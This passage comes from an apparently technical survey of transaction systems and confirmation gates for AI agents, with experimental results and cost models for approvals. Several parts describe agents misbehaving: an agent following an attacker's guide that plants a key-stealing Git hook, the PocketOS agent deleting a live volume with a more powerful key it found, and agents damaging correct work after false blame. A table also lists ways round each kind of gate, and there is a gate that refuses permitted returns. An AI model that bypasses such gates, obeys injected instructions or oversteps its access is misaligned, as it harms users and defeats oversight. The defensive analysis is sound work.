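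Other agents may be working on the same booking, so Atomix also puts transactions in order. Each gets a number called an *epoch*. Each resource r has a *frontier*, a number that shows how far the earlier work on that resource has finished. A sealed transaction T may commit only if:

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Here R(T) is the set of resources that T has read or may change, and e(T) is the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. The orchestrator may raise a resource's frontier to e only after every transaction on that resource with a lower epoch has committed or aborted.

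Suppose agent A, with epoch 5, is changing the dates of a hotel booking. Agent B, with epoch 7, has read the old dates and is about to email them to the guest. B finishes first, but its email has to wait because the booking's frontier is at 5. Once A commits, the orchestrator raises the frontier to 7. B now meets the condition, but Atomix keeps a version number for each resource and detects that the booking has changed since B read it. It aborts B, discards the email and lets B try again with the new dates. An agent working on a different booking doesn't have to wait for A or B.

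In a simulated test with four agents cancelling and changing the same orders, Atomix committed no conflicting changes in 100 runs. Locking an order only during each call allowed about five conflicts per run, because another agent could change the order while the first was still planning. Holding one lock for the whole task also prevented every conflict, but it made agents wait even when they were working on different orders. With 64 agents, this wait averaged 2.4 seconds per task, while there was no such wait with Atomix.

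### What the tests of Atomix measured

In their main test, Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 handle customer service tasks for a simulated shop while they injected faults into its tool calls. Some calls failed before acting, some acted but lost the reply, and some ran twice. A task counted as a clean success only if it reached its goal without leaving duplicates or unwanted effects. The table gives the share of clean successes for five of the eight methods, with 30 tasks in each cell.

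| Method | Faults in 10% of calls | Faults in 30% of calls | Faults in bursts, about 12% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 67% |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 63% | 53% | 57% |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 40% | 3% | 60% |
| Saga with compensating actions | 37% | 7% | 43% |
| No transaction | 27% | 0% | 60% |

With faults in 30% of calls, every method except Atomix and checkpoint replay fell to between 0% and 7%. Atomix and checkpoint replay differed by only one task, 17 against 16, so they are statistically tied. They were also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs per method at the lower fault rate.

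In the last column, where faults came three in a row, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks and an agent without transactions succeeded in 60%. Real outages often hit several calls in a row, so Atomix's advantage in ordinary use is probably smaller than the 30% column suggests. The samples are also small, and even with no faults Atomix completed only six of ten tasks, because the model itself often failed.

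Atomix handles effects that can't be undone better than checkpoint replay does. The researchers ran 500 trials in which an agent asked to send an email and its task then had to abort, for example because of a timeout or a stale read. Atomix released none of the 500 emails, checkpoint replay released 200, a saga released 400, and an agent without transactions released all 500. In another 500 trials the email was valid, and every method delivered every one, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking all emails. Try-confirm-cancel also released no invalid emails, but it needed about 50 lines of special code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix.

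The result of 0 in 500 depends on the adapter putting the email tool in the right class. When the researchers deliberately misclassified the tool, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. A mistake in the adapter's list of resources can be as serious. Listing too many only made agents wait for each other more often, but listing too few let through 66 conflicts in 200 trials. When in doubt, it is therefore safer to choose the irreversible class and the broader list.

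An action's reversibility class can also go out of date. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks an agent's irreversible actions while other agents' notes in their shared memory are still unconfirmed. It might hold a refund until the note that the order qualifies has passed its checks. The system gives each tool one fixed label, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't account for a refund that becomes final when the payment settles.

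### Checking the whole task before it commits

Atomix checks that a task has finished and that its information is current, but not that its effects make sense. In a test, it committed all 22 invalid changes. It committed none after the researchers added their own check before the commit.

Cordon, which Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present as a transaction system for agents, makes such checks part of its commit condition:

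commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

The arrow means that Cordon may commit task T only if T meets all three conditions on the right. The task must be valid under C, which combines the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. All external effects E must still be waiting in an outbox. The local writes W and deletions D must be recoverable, so Cordon makes them in a separate copy of the files and applies them to the real folder only at the end.

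Whether an action is valid can depend on several steps together. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains an access key, summarises the log and prepares a message to the engineers' chat channel. Each step is routine on its own, but together they could leak the key. Cordon records which earlier results each step used, so it can stop the message if the summary contains the key, even reworded or encoded.

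Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit, while a set of checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the tasks around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the result doesn't show how it would handle risks its rules don't cover.

Their rollback test is closer to everyday mistakes. A scripted agent damaged a project in five ways, three times each. Cordon restored the files well enough for work to continue in all 15 trials, with a median rollback time of about 4 milliseconds. `git restore` failed every time, mostly because it leaves untracked files alone. A Git reset followed by `git clean` succeeded in 12 trials and failed in the three where the agent had changed file permissions.

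The two systems would treat the trip differently. Cordon would keep the three reservations in its outbox along with the email, so an abandoned trip would cost nothing. But the agent could not include the hotel's confirmation number in the email, because the hotel would not have issued one yet.

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) proposed committing after every round of work instead of at the end of the task. In each round, the agent explores some data, runs code and checks the result. If the result passes, the agent adds it to the workspace. Otherwise it discards the attempt and retries, at most twice. The check includes a search for errors, a language model's review of the work, and a measurement of whether the evidence makes a small model more confident in the code.

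On 104 data analysis tasks, this agent scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Claude Code with the same language model. When Sun and colleagues let failed attempts into the workspace and the agent's memory, its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. Keeping unfinished work separate can therefore help the agent itself, because its later steps don't build on earlier mistakes. However, the tasks involved no emails, payments or other outside effects, and a confidence score is weak evidence for committing an action that can't be undone.

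Staging also lets the orchestrator inspect what a call has actually done. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes comparing the staged changes with the approved ones before anything commits. Suppose an agent has approval to mark an invoice as paid, but a database trigger also changes the supplier's account number. Checking the staged rows would reveal the second change, which a check of the request would miss.

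Holding back an action's effects can also reveal what the action was for. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that follows a setup guide written by an attacker. The guide tells it to install a Git hook, a script that Git runs at every commit. Many honest projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block legitimate work. Kairos, the researchers' monitoring system, holds the new file back and lets the agent continue with a staged copy. When the agent makes its next Git commit, the hook tries to send the user's private key to the attacker. Kairos blocks that request and discards the hook.

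Kairos runs the agent inside a virtual machine and monitors the files and network requests that leave it. This lets it detect effects that Atomix misses, because Atomix holds only the calls that go through its adapters. If an agent writes a script that contacts a mail server directly, the email bypasses Atomix. Kairos detects the email only as a network request and has to infer what the request is for.

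### Failures between the tool and the task

A task can produce the wrong result even when every call in it succeeds. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* lists eight ways this can happen and compares them with the failures that existing systems are designed to prevent.

| Failure | Example | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | An invoice payment goes through, the reply gets lost, and the agent pays again | Partly | Partly |
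| Missing effect | The payment never went through, but the task commits as if it had | No | No |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund for a payment that never went through | Partly | Partly |
| Residue | The task aborts, but a nonrefundable ticket remains | Yes | Yes |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before the manager decides, and the manager says no | Yes | Partly |
| Contaminated plan | Invitations name a room that an abandoned plan had reserved and then released | Yes | No |
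| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same file | Partly | No |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | No | No |

The entries reflect what each system's designers say it covers, and a "yes" still assumes correct classes and working compensating actions.

Duplicated, missing and orphaned effects all begin when the agent gets no reply to an action, such as paying an invoice, and has to guess whether it went through. Holding the payment until the end of the task doesn't help, because the uncertainty begins only when the payment is released.

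Databases in a two-phase commit can also be left in doubt, but they follow a recovery procedure that eventually settles the outcome. An outside payment service doesn't take part in such a procedure, so it has to accept idempotency keys or offer some other way to find out what happened, such as a status page the orchestrator can query. If it does neither, then after a crash Cordon doesn't resend an effect that may already have been sent, but records it for someone to examine.

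No orchestrator can control phantom compensation, since it can't undo what the supplier did in response to an offer. It can only keep the supplier from seeing an offer too early. Even that isn't always possible, because an agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to find out whether the other side will accept it.

### What holding effects back costs

The most obvious drawback is delay. If a task takes six hours, an email the agent writes in the first few minutes arrives almost six hours late. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that a transaction cover one phase of a long workflow instead of all of it. The email then goes out sooner, but a failure in a later phase can no longer stop it. In Cordon's 45-task test, when the approver accepted everything, the system raised the average time per task from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including approvals.

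The agent also has to keep working without the real results of held actions. After it receives a reply that an email is queued, it may write "customer informed" in the customer's file. If the task aborts, that note is false, so the orchestrator has to hold it back along with the email. Kairos applies this rule to anything based on a stand-in reply. It can't erase the reply from the agent's memory, so it notifies the agent when it refuses a held action. A stand-in won't work for some requests, such as fetching a web page, because the agent needs the real contents. Kairos has to decide at once whether to allow these.

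These interruptions do more harm when a task has several of them. Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on open-ended tasks in which attackers had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their normal success, but tasks that continued past two or more kept only 62%.

A longer wait also gives the facts behind an action more time to change. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) describe an agent waiting to put a validated dataset into service. Meanwhile, someone may add an audit note to the record or mark the validation as failed. Both changes raise the record's version number, but only the failed validation makes the action unsafe. In 1,600 trials with harmless changes, a version-number check blocked the action 80% of the time. Atomix also compares version numbers, so it would probably repeat some work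 unnecessarily.

A more precise check puts the condition into the statement that makes the change:

`UPDATE datasets SET live = true WHERE id = 9 AND validation = 'passed'`

This kind of check blocked none of the harmless cases and let through no unsafe change that its conditions covered. But Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards the conditions didn't cover, and all five got through. A version check is therefore safer when nobody can list everything the action depends on. The orchestrator should record the version itself when the agent reads the data. When the researchers relied on the version number the language model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change, because some models often wrote a different number from the one they were given.

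Even after every check has passed, the orchestrator can't guarantee that several irreversible effects will either all happen or all not happen. Suppose a task ends with a bank transfer to a supplier and a filing with the tax office. Atomix sends them one after the other. If the transfer succeeds but the tax office rejects the filing, Atomix retries a limited number of times, stops, and records which effect succeeded and which failed. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* argues that no orchestrator can do better unless the bank and the tax office let it prepare each action first and commit it later.

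Releasing the effects in a suitable order can reduce the risk, as it did in the software release, where the pivot came before the retriable steps. But if the bank and the tax office can both refuse, the task has two pivots, and someone has to decide in advance which effect the company would rather be left with if only one goes through.

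## Choosing which actions must wait for confirmation

A *confirmation gate* makes an action, such as a bank transfer to a supplier, wait until a person or a program approves it. Each approval takes time, so a team needs a way to pick the actions that justify the delay.

### When asking is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a chance p of being wrong, and a wrong one costs L. L is the *residual loss*, the damage that remains after the best available recovery. Without a gate, the team loses pL on average. A gate costs c per question and stops a share d of the wrong actions, called its *catch rate*, so the average cost with a gate is p(1 − d)L + c. Asking is worth the difference:

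pL − [p(1 − d)L + c] = p × d × L − c

The table uses p = 0.001 and c = $1. Its catch rates are close to those in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which gives 13.6% for human reviewers and 89% for an automatic classifier.

| Residual loss | Gate catches 90% | Gate catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $0.18 − $1 = −$0.82 | $0.02 − $1 = −$0.98 |
| $20,000 | $18 − $1 = $17 | $2 − $1 = $1 |

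If a mistake costs $200, asking a thousand questions costs $1,000 and prevents at most one mistake on average, so even a perfect gate would lose money. Even the weak gate is worth having when a mistake costs $20,000. Asking breaks even when L = c/(p × d), where L is the loss from a mistake, c is the cost of asking, p is the probability that an action is a mistake, and d is the fraction of mistakes the gate catches. The break-even loss is about $1,100 for the strong gate and $10,000 for the weak one.

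A cost of $1 is realistic for a short question. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), the median approval decision took 16 to 39 seconds, depending on how much information the request included. At $100 an hour, that costs $0.45 to $1.07, not counting the time the person takes to get back to other work.

Reversibility enters the rule through L, the residual loss. A read-only action has none. For a restorable action, L is only the time needed to notice the mistake and fix it. For a compensable action, L is whatever the compensation takes. For an irreversible action, L is the damage itself, which may still be tiny, as with the misspelt greeting.

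Other rules use only part of this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends asking whenever an action is irreversible, its chance of success is below a threshold, or its cost exceeds a budget. An agent following that rule would ask before every email, and also before opening a file it was unsure about. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) objects to the success threshold because equally likely failures can have different consequences, such as opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person.

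Often nobody can estimate L for every call, so the decision has to be based on the action's class instead. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting the agent take read-only actions freely and restorable ones with a notice afterward. They say it should ask before taking compensable actions, unless these fit a budget approved in advance, and should never take irreversible ones on its own authority. The notice helps because many actions can be undone only for a limited time, and a mistake is easier to repair when someone hears about it at once.

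### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't account for harmless actions that the gate stops by mistake. If the gate blocks a fraction f of harmless actions (the *false-block rate*) and each false block costs B, asking is worth (1 − p) × f × B less. Participants in Hossain and colleagues' experiment rejected between 8% and 14% of the harmless requests. If f is 14% and B is $10, false blocks cost $1.40 per question, which is more than the question itself costs. The strong gate's break-even point then rises from $1,100 to about $2,700. Half the requests in the experiment were malicious, which may have made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

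The value of p also varies among actions of the same kind. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, had agents finish a task correctly and then falsely blamed them for a later problem. In one case, an agent deleted a working security certificate setting after a manager complained, even though it had recognised that this would break the website's secure connection. The worst-affected of 14 models damaged correct work in 60% of runs. With p = 0.6 and a $200 loss, even the weak gate is worth $11. A gate could reasonably use a much higher p when a destructive action follows an unchecked complaint.

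A rule based on expected loss can also let an agent risk disaster without asking. If an action has a one-in-ten-million chance of destroying a company worth $5 million, its expected loss is 50 cents, so the agent would not ask for confirmation if asking costs $1. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a separate limit on the probability that the loss will exceed some unacceptable amount. It also treats an action as inadmissible when nobody knows whether the agent has authority for it, whatever the expected benefit.

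The catch rate probably falls as questions become more frequent, so adding a question about one action can make reviewers less likely to catch mistakes in all the others. Saving a copy before an overwrite usually costs far less than asking, and can reduce L from thousands of dollars to a few minutes' work. A team should try to lower L first, then ask about whatever loss is left.

### Instructions and enforced gates

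The simplest gate is a sentence in the agent's prompt, such as "ask before you force-push". It is easy to add, but the agent has to remember and apply it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) reports that agents routinely violate such instructions after 30 or more tool calls, when the sentence is buried under tool output. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested 17 leading models on tasks that an agent should sometimes stop, gives another reason to doubt this gate, concluding that knowing when not to act "remains unsolved".

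*AIRGuard* (2026) compares the two approaches. Attacks on the agent succeeded 22% of the time with no security policy, 17% with the policy only in the prompt, and 4% when a program enforced the policy on each tool call. But enforcement also interfered with legitimate tasks, lowering the score for useful work to 75%, while the prompt left it at 86%. Mao and colleagues found that a gate reduced the damage from false accusations by 74%, but it relied on live signals from their benchmark that an ordinary company would have to build.

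Enforced gates can sit in several places, and each has its own way around it.

| Gate | Where it acts | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool hook | On the agent's side, before a call runs | A script that runs the command itself |
| Branch protection | At the Git host | An administrator's account, by default |
| Protected deployment environment | At the deployment service | An administrator's account, by default |
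| Limited credentials | At the service that receives the request | Another key that the agent finds |

A *tool hook* is a small program that runs before each tool call. In Bui's agent, OpenDev, a hook can block a call even if the prompt or approval settings allow it, or change the call's arguments, for example by adding an option that only previews the result. Bui argues that removing a dangerous tool from the agent's list is safer still, because an agent can't look for exceptions to a rule about a tool it isn't shown. Removing tools works well for an agent that only plans or reviews, but it does little for one that keeps a general shell, because the shell can do most of what the removed tools did.

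OpenDev also lets users save approvals across sessions. Bui's reason is that people who have to approve the same command every day end up approving everything. But saved approvals can be too broad. One kind matches the start of a command, so an approval for `git` also covers `git push`, even with `--force`.

Limited credentials can block an action without a system having to recognise the command. If the agent's key can't delete a volume, the request fails however the agent phrases it. The PocketOS agent got past such a limit by finding a key with more permissions in an unrelated file, so the keys an agent can read matter as much as the one it was meant to use.

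### A gate for a history rewrite

Local Git history needs protection when an agent rewrites it, but the agent should rarely have to ask for confirmation first. The old commits stay recoverable for about 30 days, so a bad rebase might take five minutes to fix, which is about $8 of someone's time. If each confirmation costs $1 and catches 90% of bad rebases, requiring it is worthwhile only when more than 14% of the agent's rebases are wrong.

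A hook can reduce the loss further by creating a backup branch at the current tip and saving the working files before any rebase, amend or reset, and by blocking the command if either step fails. The branch protects the old history for as long as it exists, and the saved files cover edits that Git has never stored. OpenDev keeps such file snapshots in a separate "shadow" repository, but they exclude files on the project's ignore list, such as local settings and passwords, and a scheduled cleanup removes snapshots older than seven days.

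The hook should require confirmation only when a command would destroy something the hook can't copy, or would destroy the copies. That includes `git clean -x` when ignored files have no other backup, and the commands that expire the reflog and prune the repository. A script that calls `git rebase` internally would bypass the hook, but the earlier commits could still be recovered from the reflog, so the remaining risk is acceptable.

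### A gate for a force push to a shared branch

A local hook is too weak a safeguard against force pushes, because the command can be written in many ways and can destroy other people's work. The Git host should refuse them. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a protection rule blocks force pushes and deletion by default, but it exempts administrators unless someone turns on the setting that forbids bypassing. An agent often works under its user's account, and if that user is an administrator, the rule doesn't stop the agent. It therefore needs its own account without administrator rights.

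Refusing to force-push to a shared branch does little harm, since the agent can nearly always push to a new branch and propose the change from there. In the rare case where the team wants to rewrite the shared branch, GitHub can allow specific people to force-push. That permission can't be limited to a single push, so the safest arrangement is for one of those people to run the command personally, using `--force-with-lease` with the commit they expect at the branch's tip.

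Before a force push, a program should fetch the branch, list the commits that would disappear and save the old tip as a backup branch on the server. It should skip the backup if the push is meant to remove a leaked password, because the backup would keep the password available. The author of the disappearing commits is the best person to approve the push because they know whether the commits matter.

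Even with a backup, the push can disrupt everyone who has built on the old history. If ten colleagues each lose 15 minutes, that costs $250. If 1% of such pushes are mistaken, a confirmation question that catches 90% of the mistakes saves an average of $1.25 per push, after subtracting the $1 cost of asking. A question that catches only 10% loses 75 cents per push, which is another reason to rely on refusing such pushes rather than on somebody noticing the mistake.

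### A gate for a production deployment

A deployment takes longer to review, and if a reviewer needs 15 minutes, c rises from $1 to $25. Suppose 5% of deployments are faulty. If a faulty canary release causes 1,200 failed requests at 10 cents each, the residual loss is $120. A reviewer who catches 90% of faults then saves an average of $5.40 per deployment, which is less than the $25 review costs. An automatic rollback is a better use of the money. If the deployment also deletes a database column and a mistake would cost $20,000, a reviewer who catches only 10% of faults saves an average of $100, so the review is worthwhile.

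A team can therefore let routine deployments through after automatic checks and send those with destructive migrations to a separate *protected environment*. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a setup in which the team lists up to six people or groups as reviewers, and one approval is enough. The job can't read the environment's passwords and keys until that approval arrives, so the agent can't skip the wait and deploy by hand unless it has access to another copy of them.

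By default, the account that starts a deployment may also approve it, so an agent working under a reviewer's account might approve its own job. Giving the agent its own account and banning self-review prevents this. Administrators can bypass the rules unless the team forbids it. If a repository has no protected branches, the option to deploy only from protected branches lets every branch deploy. According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, private repositories get required reviewers only on the Enterprise plan.

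GitHub also offers a wait timer that can delay a job for up to 30 days. The delay gives people a chance to object, but it only helps if someone looks at the job before it runs.

### What the request has to show

A reviewer can only judge what the request contains. "Delete volume?" would not have exposed the error at PocketOS, where the agent mistook the volume for part of the test environment. A useful request would have named the live database and shown that its backups were in the same volume. The program that runs the gate should get these facts from the affected systems, since the agent's description may repeat its mistake.

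| The request shows | Force push | Deployment with a migration |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | "Fix the typo in my last commit" | "Release version 2.1.0" |
| Exact target | `main`, with the full names of the old and new tips | Live checkout service, with the build's checksum |
| What is lost | A colleague's commit from 14:05 | 12,400 old phone numbers |
| Recovery path | Backup branch on the server | Copied column, which the engineer on duty can restore in 20 minutes |
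| When recovery expires | In 30 days, when a cleanup deletes the branch | In 14 days, when a cleanup deletes the copy |

In the force push, the mismatch between the first and third rows is enough to reveal the mistake. Hossain and colleagues designed similar requests, which quote the user's original restriction, show the exact action, state its consequence when combined with earlier steps, and link each claim to evidence. In their example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps earlier it copied raw invoice rows into report.csv, and it now asks to send that file. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so a request that shows only the next step looks harmless.

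In the experiment, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve six harmless and six malicious requests. Those who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the malicious ones. Showing the exact arguments, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps produced most of the improvement, lowering the share to 32.5%. Arranging the same facts around the consequence lowered it to 24.2%, but this further improvement is uncertain because the adjusted estimate ranges from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more.

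An approval also has to apply to one exact action. If the action's arguments change after the review, the gate should require a new approval. GitHub can do this for proposed code changes by dismissing an approval when the changes no longer match what the reviewer saw.

### One approval for a whole task

If an orchestrator can hold back a task's effects, it can ask for confirmation once before the commit instead of at every call. Asking 20 questions about 20 file edits costs $20, while reading the combined result might take two minutes and cost about $3. The single review can also be better because the reviewer sees the raw invoice rows and the outgoing email together.

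Separate confirmation requests make more sense than a single one when the agent needs a real result to continue, such as a confirmed booking, or when the complete list of actions is too long for anyone to read carefully. Two irreversible effects may also need separate answers, since a reviewer might accept a bank transfer but reject a tax filing. In a task that lasts for days, one approval per phase is a reasonable compromise. The orchestrator should request approval shortly before it releases the effects, so that the facts have less time to change after the reviewer approves.

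### Finer classes did not reduce interruptions

To test whether better classes would let agents ask for confirmation less often, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, on two benchmarks of simulated office and customer service tasks. Of these runs, 1,209 were ordinary and 949 contained instructions planted by an attacker. They counted *approval points*, the calls at which a given policy would have required confirmation.

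| Policy | Approval points in ordinary runs | Attack actions it would have stopped to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about every write | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Reversibility classes with session tracking | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| The same, with saved copies of files | 1,903 | 29 of 29 |

Sorting actions into classes led to nine more questions than asking about every write. In 1,196 of the 1,209 ordinary runs, the two approaches led to the same number of questions. Saving copies removed only one question, because only one file change in the ordinary runs met the conditions for it. These agents mostly booked, ordered and sent things, so few of their writes were restorable. A coding agent edits files much more often and might benefit much more, but the replay doesn't test that. The replay also left out the pre-approved budget for compensable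 actions, which is the part of the suggested policy most likely to reduce the number of questions.

The classes did cover 11 more attack actions, but only because a web request counted as a possible leak once the agent had read data. When the researchers treated web requests as ordinary reads, coverage fell back to 18. The 29 actions also leave out 18 other successful attacks that the researchers could not link to a particular call. A replay can show where a policy would have required confirmation, but not how the person would have answered.

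### POLAR: refusing actions without a good enough undo

POLAR, the planning program that looks for an undo before a call runs, refuses calls by itself. A person writes a list for it in advance, using five kinds of relation, and gives each entry a weight w between 0 and 1 to show how confident they are in it.

| Relation | Score of the undo step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another tool reverses the action exactly | w | Locking and unlocking an account |
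| The action is reversible while a condition holds | w if it holds now, otherwise 0 | Changing the baggage on a reservation |
| Another tool compensates at a loss | w × (1 − loss) | Changing flights for a price difference |
| The action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| The effect leaves the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate |

When an agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR goes through them from last to first and looks up a way to undo each one. It then joins the undo steps into a sequence. The sequence's score is that of its weakest step:

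φ(π) = min φ(u), over all steps u in π

POLAR refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. Suppose a baggage change scores 0.99, and a flight change with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 scores 0.855. Together they score 0.855 and pass. If the loss were 0.20, the flight change would score 0.76 and POLAR would refuse both. Adding an emailed certificate would bring the score to zero.

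Taking the minimum across steps means that one irreversible step gives the whole action a low score, even if the other steps are safe. But ten steps that each lose 10% get the same score as one such step. The score also measures the share of an action that can be recovered, not the amount of money at stake, so it is only a rough substitute for L.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. They used six models in three kinds of business, with 150 attempts per combination. The table gives the average task reward, from 0 to 1, without and with POLAR. The two strongest agents are at the bottom.

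| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

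POLAR improved eight of the 18 combinations. When Kang and colleagues reanalysed the results using only matching attempts, the 95% interval for POLAR's effect lay entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below it in four. Qwen3.5-27B did worse with POLAR in all three businesses. A stronger agent makes fewer mistakes for the gate to prevent, so wrongful refusals weigh more, though the experiment doesn't establish this as the cause. If it is, the gate would probably reduce the performance of the much stronger models of late 2026 even more.

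The gains may not come from the search for an undo either. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, the researchers let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline tools have none, so the gate blocked nearly every change, yet the reward rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 rise with the full system.

In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because their effects leave the system, although customers may legitimately ask for both. When an action can't be undone, the agent should ask the customer to confirm it rather than refuse. POLAR has a mode that asks for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues report no comparative results for it because the surviving records conflict. This mode searches the customer's last three messages for words of consent, including "ok" and "please", so it could treat a polite question as approval.

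### Gates that read too little

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested another kind of gate on the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. A language model, the verifier, checked each change before it reached the database. Im ran 2,160 conversations, split equally among four conditions.

| Condition | What happens when the verifier rejects a change |
|---|---|
| C0 | There is no verifier |
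| C1 | The system records the rejection and makes the change anyway |
| C2 | The agent may redraft twice, and the last draft goes through even if it fails |
| C3 | The agent may redraft twice, and the system then blocks the change and ends the conversation |

Without gates, agents made a change where the task called for none in 11.1% of conversations. The rate was 19.3% on airline tasks and 0.8% on retail tasks, probably because the airline's policy requires agents to refuse under many more conditions. This may also explain why POLAR helped weak agents with airline tasks but did little for retail.

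The gates produced no statistically significant reduction. Only C3 could block a change, and in retail with GPT-4.1 it tended to make results worse. The agent correctly made or withheld a change only without the gate in 17 matched pairs, and only with it in four. That difference was not statistically significant either after Im corrected for the number of tests.

Im traced two of the retail failures to information missing from the verifier's input. To save space, the system gave the verifier only the first 800 characters of each of the last 20 messages, or of the last eight if the total was still too long. In one conversation, the order's status was cut off because it began at character 950. The verifier rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it found no confirmation of the status, and the system then blocked the change. In the other, the system had dropped the message in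 which the customer proved her identity, so the verifier kept rejecting her requests until the agent gave up. About 59% of retail tool results were longer than 800 characters.

Im did not fix the fault and repeat the test, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-informed verifier could achieve. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that gates with fixed rules can raise task success as well as safety when they block a change that would have made the task impossible to complete. A fixed rule can also read an order's status directly from the database instead of relying on a shortened summary.

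## How well people and classifiers catch dangerous actions

People who approve an agent's commands one at a time catch surprisingly few dangerous ones. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that compared human approval with *auto mode*, in which a classifier decides instead. The company was about to make auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, where they approved or rejected Claude Code's commands. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the request changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The classifier judged the same commands.

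| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. If both had checked every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve from the start.

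Anthropic was testing its own product, and the conditions may have made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. But they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were malicious, and volunteers caught between 45% and 76% of them. A person's catch rate therefore depends heavily on how often danger appears and what the request shows. The 13.6% figure is best read as an estimate for routine requests, nearly all of which are harmless.

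Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A language model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the share of harmful sessions in that mode even if people reviewed well.

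### Approval fatigue

People who approve one harmless request after another tend to stop reading them, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, which suggests that they read plans, though many of those rejections are probably about design rather than danger.

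One reason may be that a plan gives a reviewer more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of file changes provide the most information, while most approval requests in current products show a raw command on a single line.

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, shows the same pattern. In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026), Giri and Raina report that over one week, Kiro asked users to approve 15.8% of its tool calls, and they approved 97.1% of those.

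Many people turn off permission requests altogether. In the Kiro data, 13.4% of sessions started with every tool approved in advance, and 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any command that starts with `python`, which can run any code.

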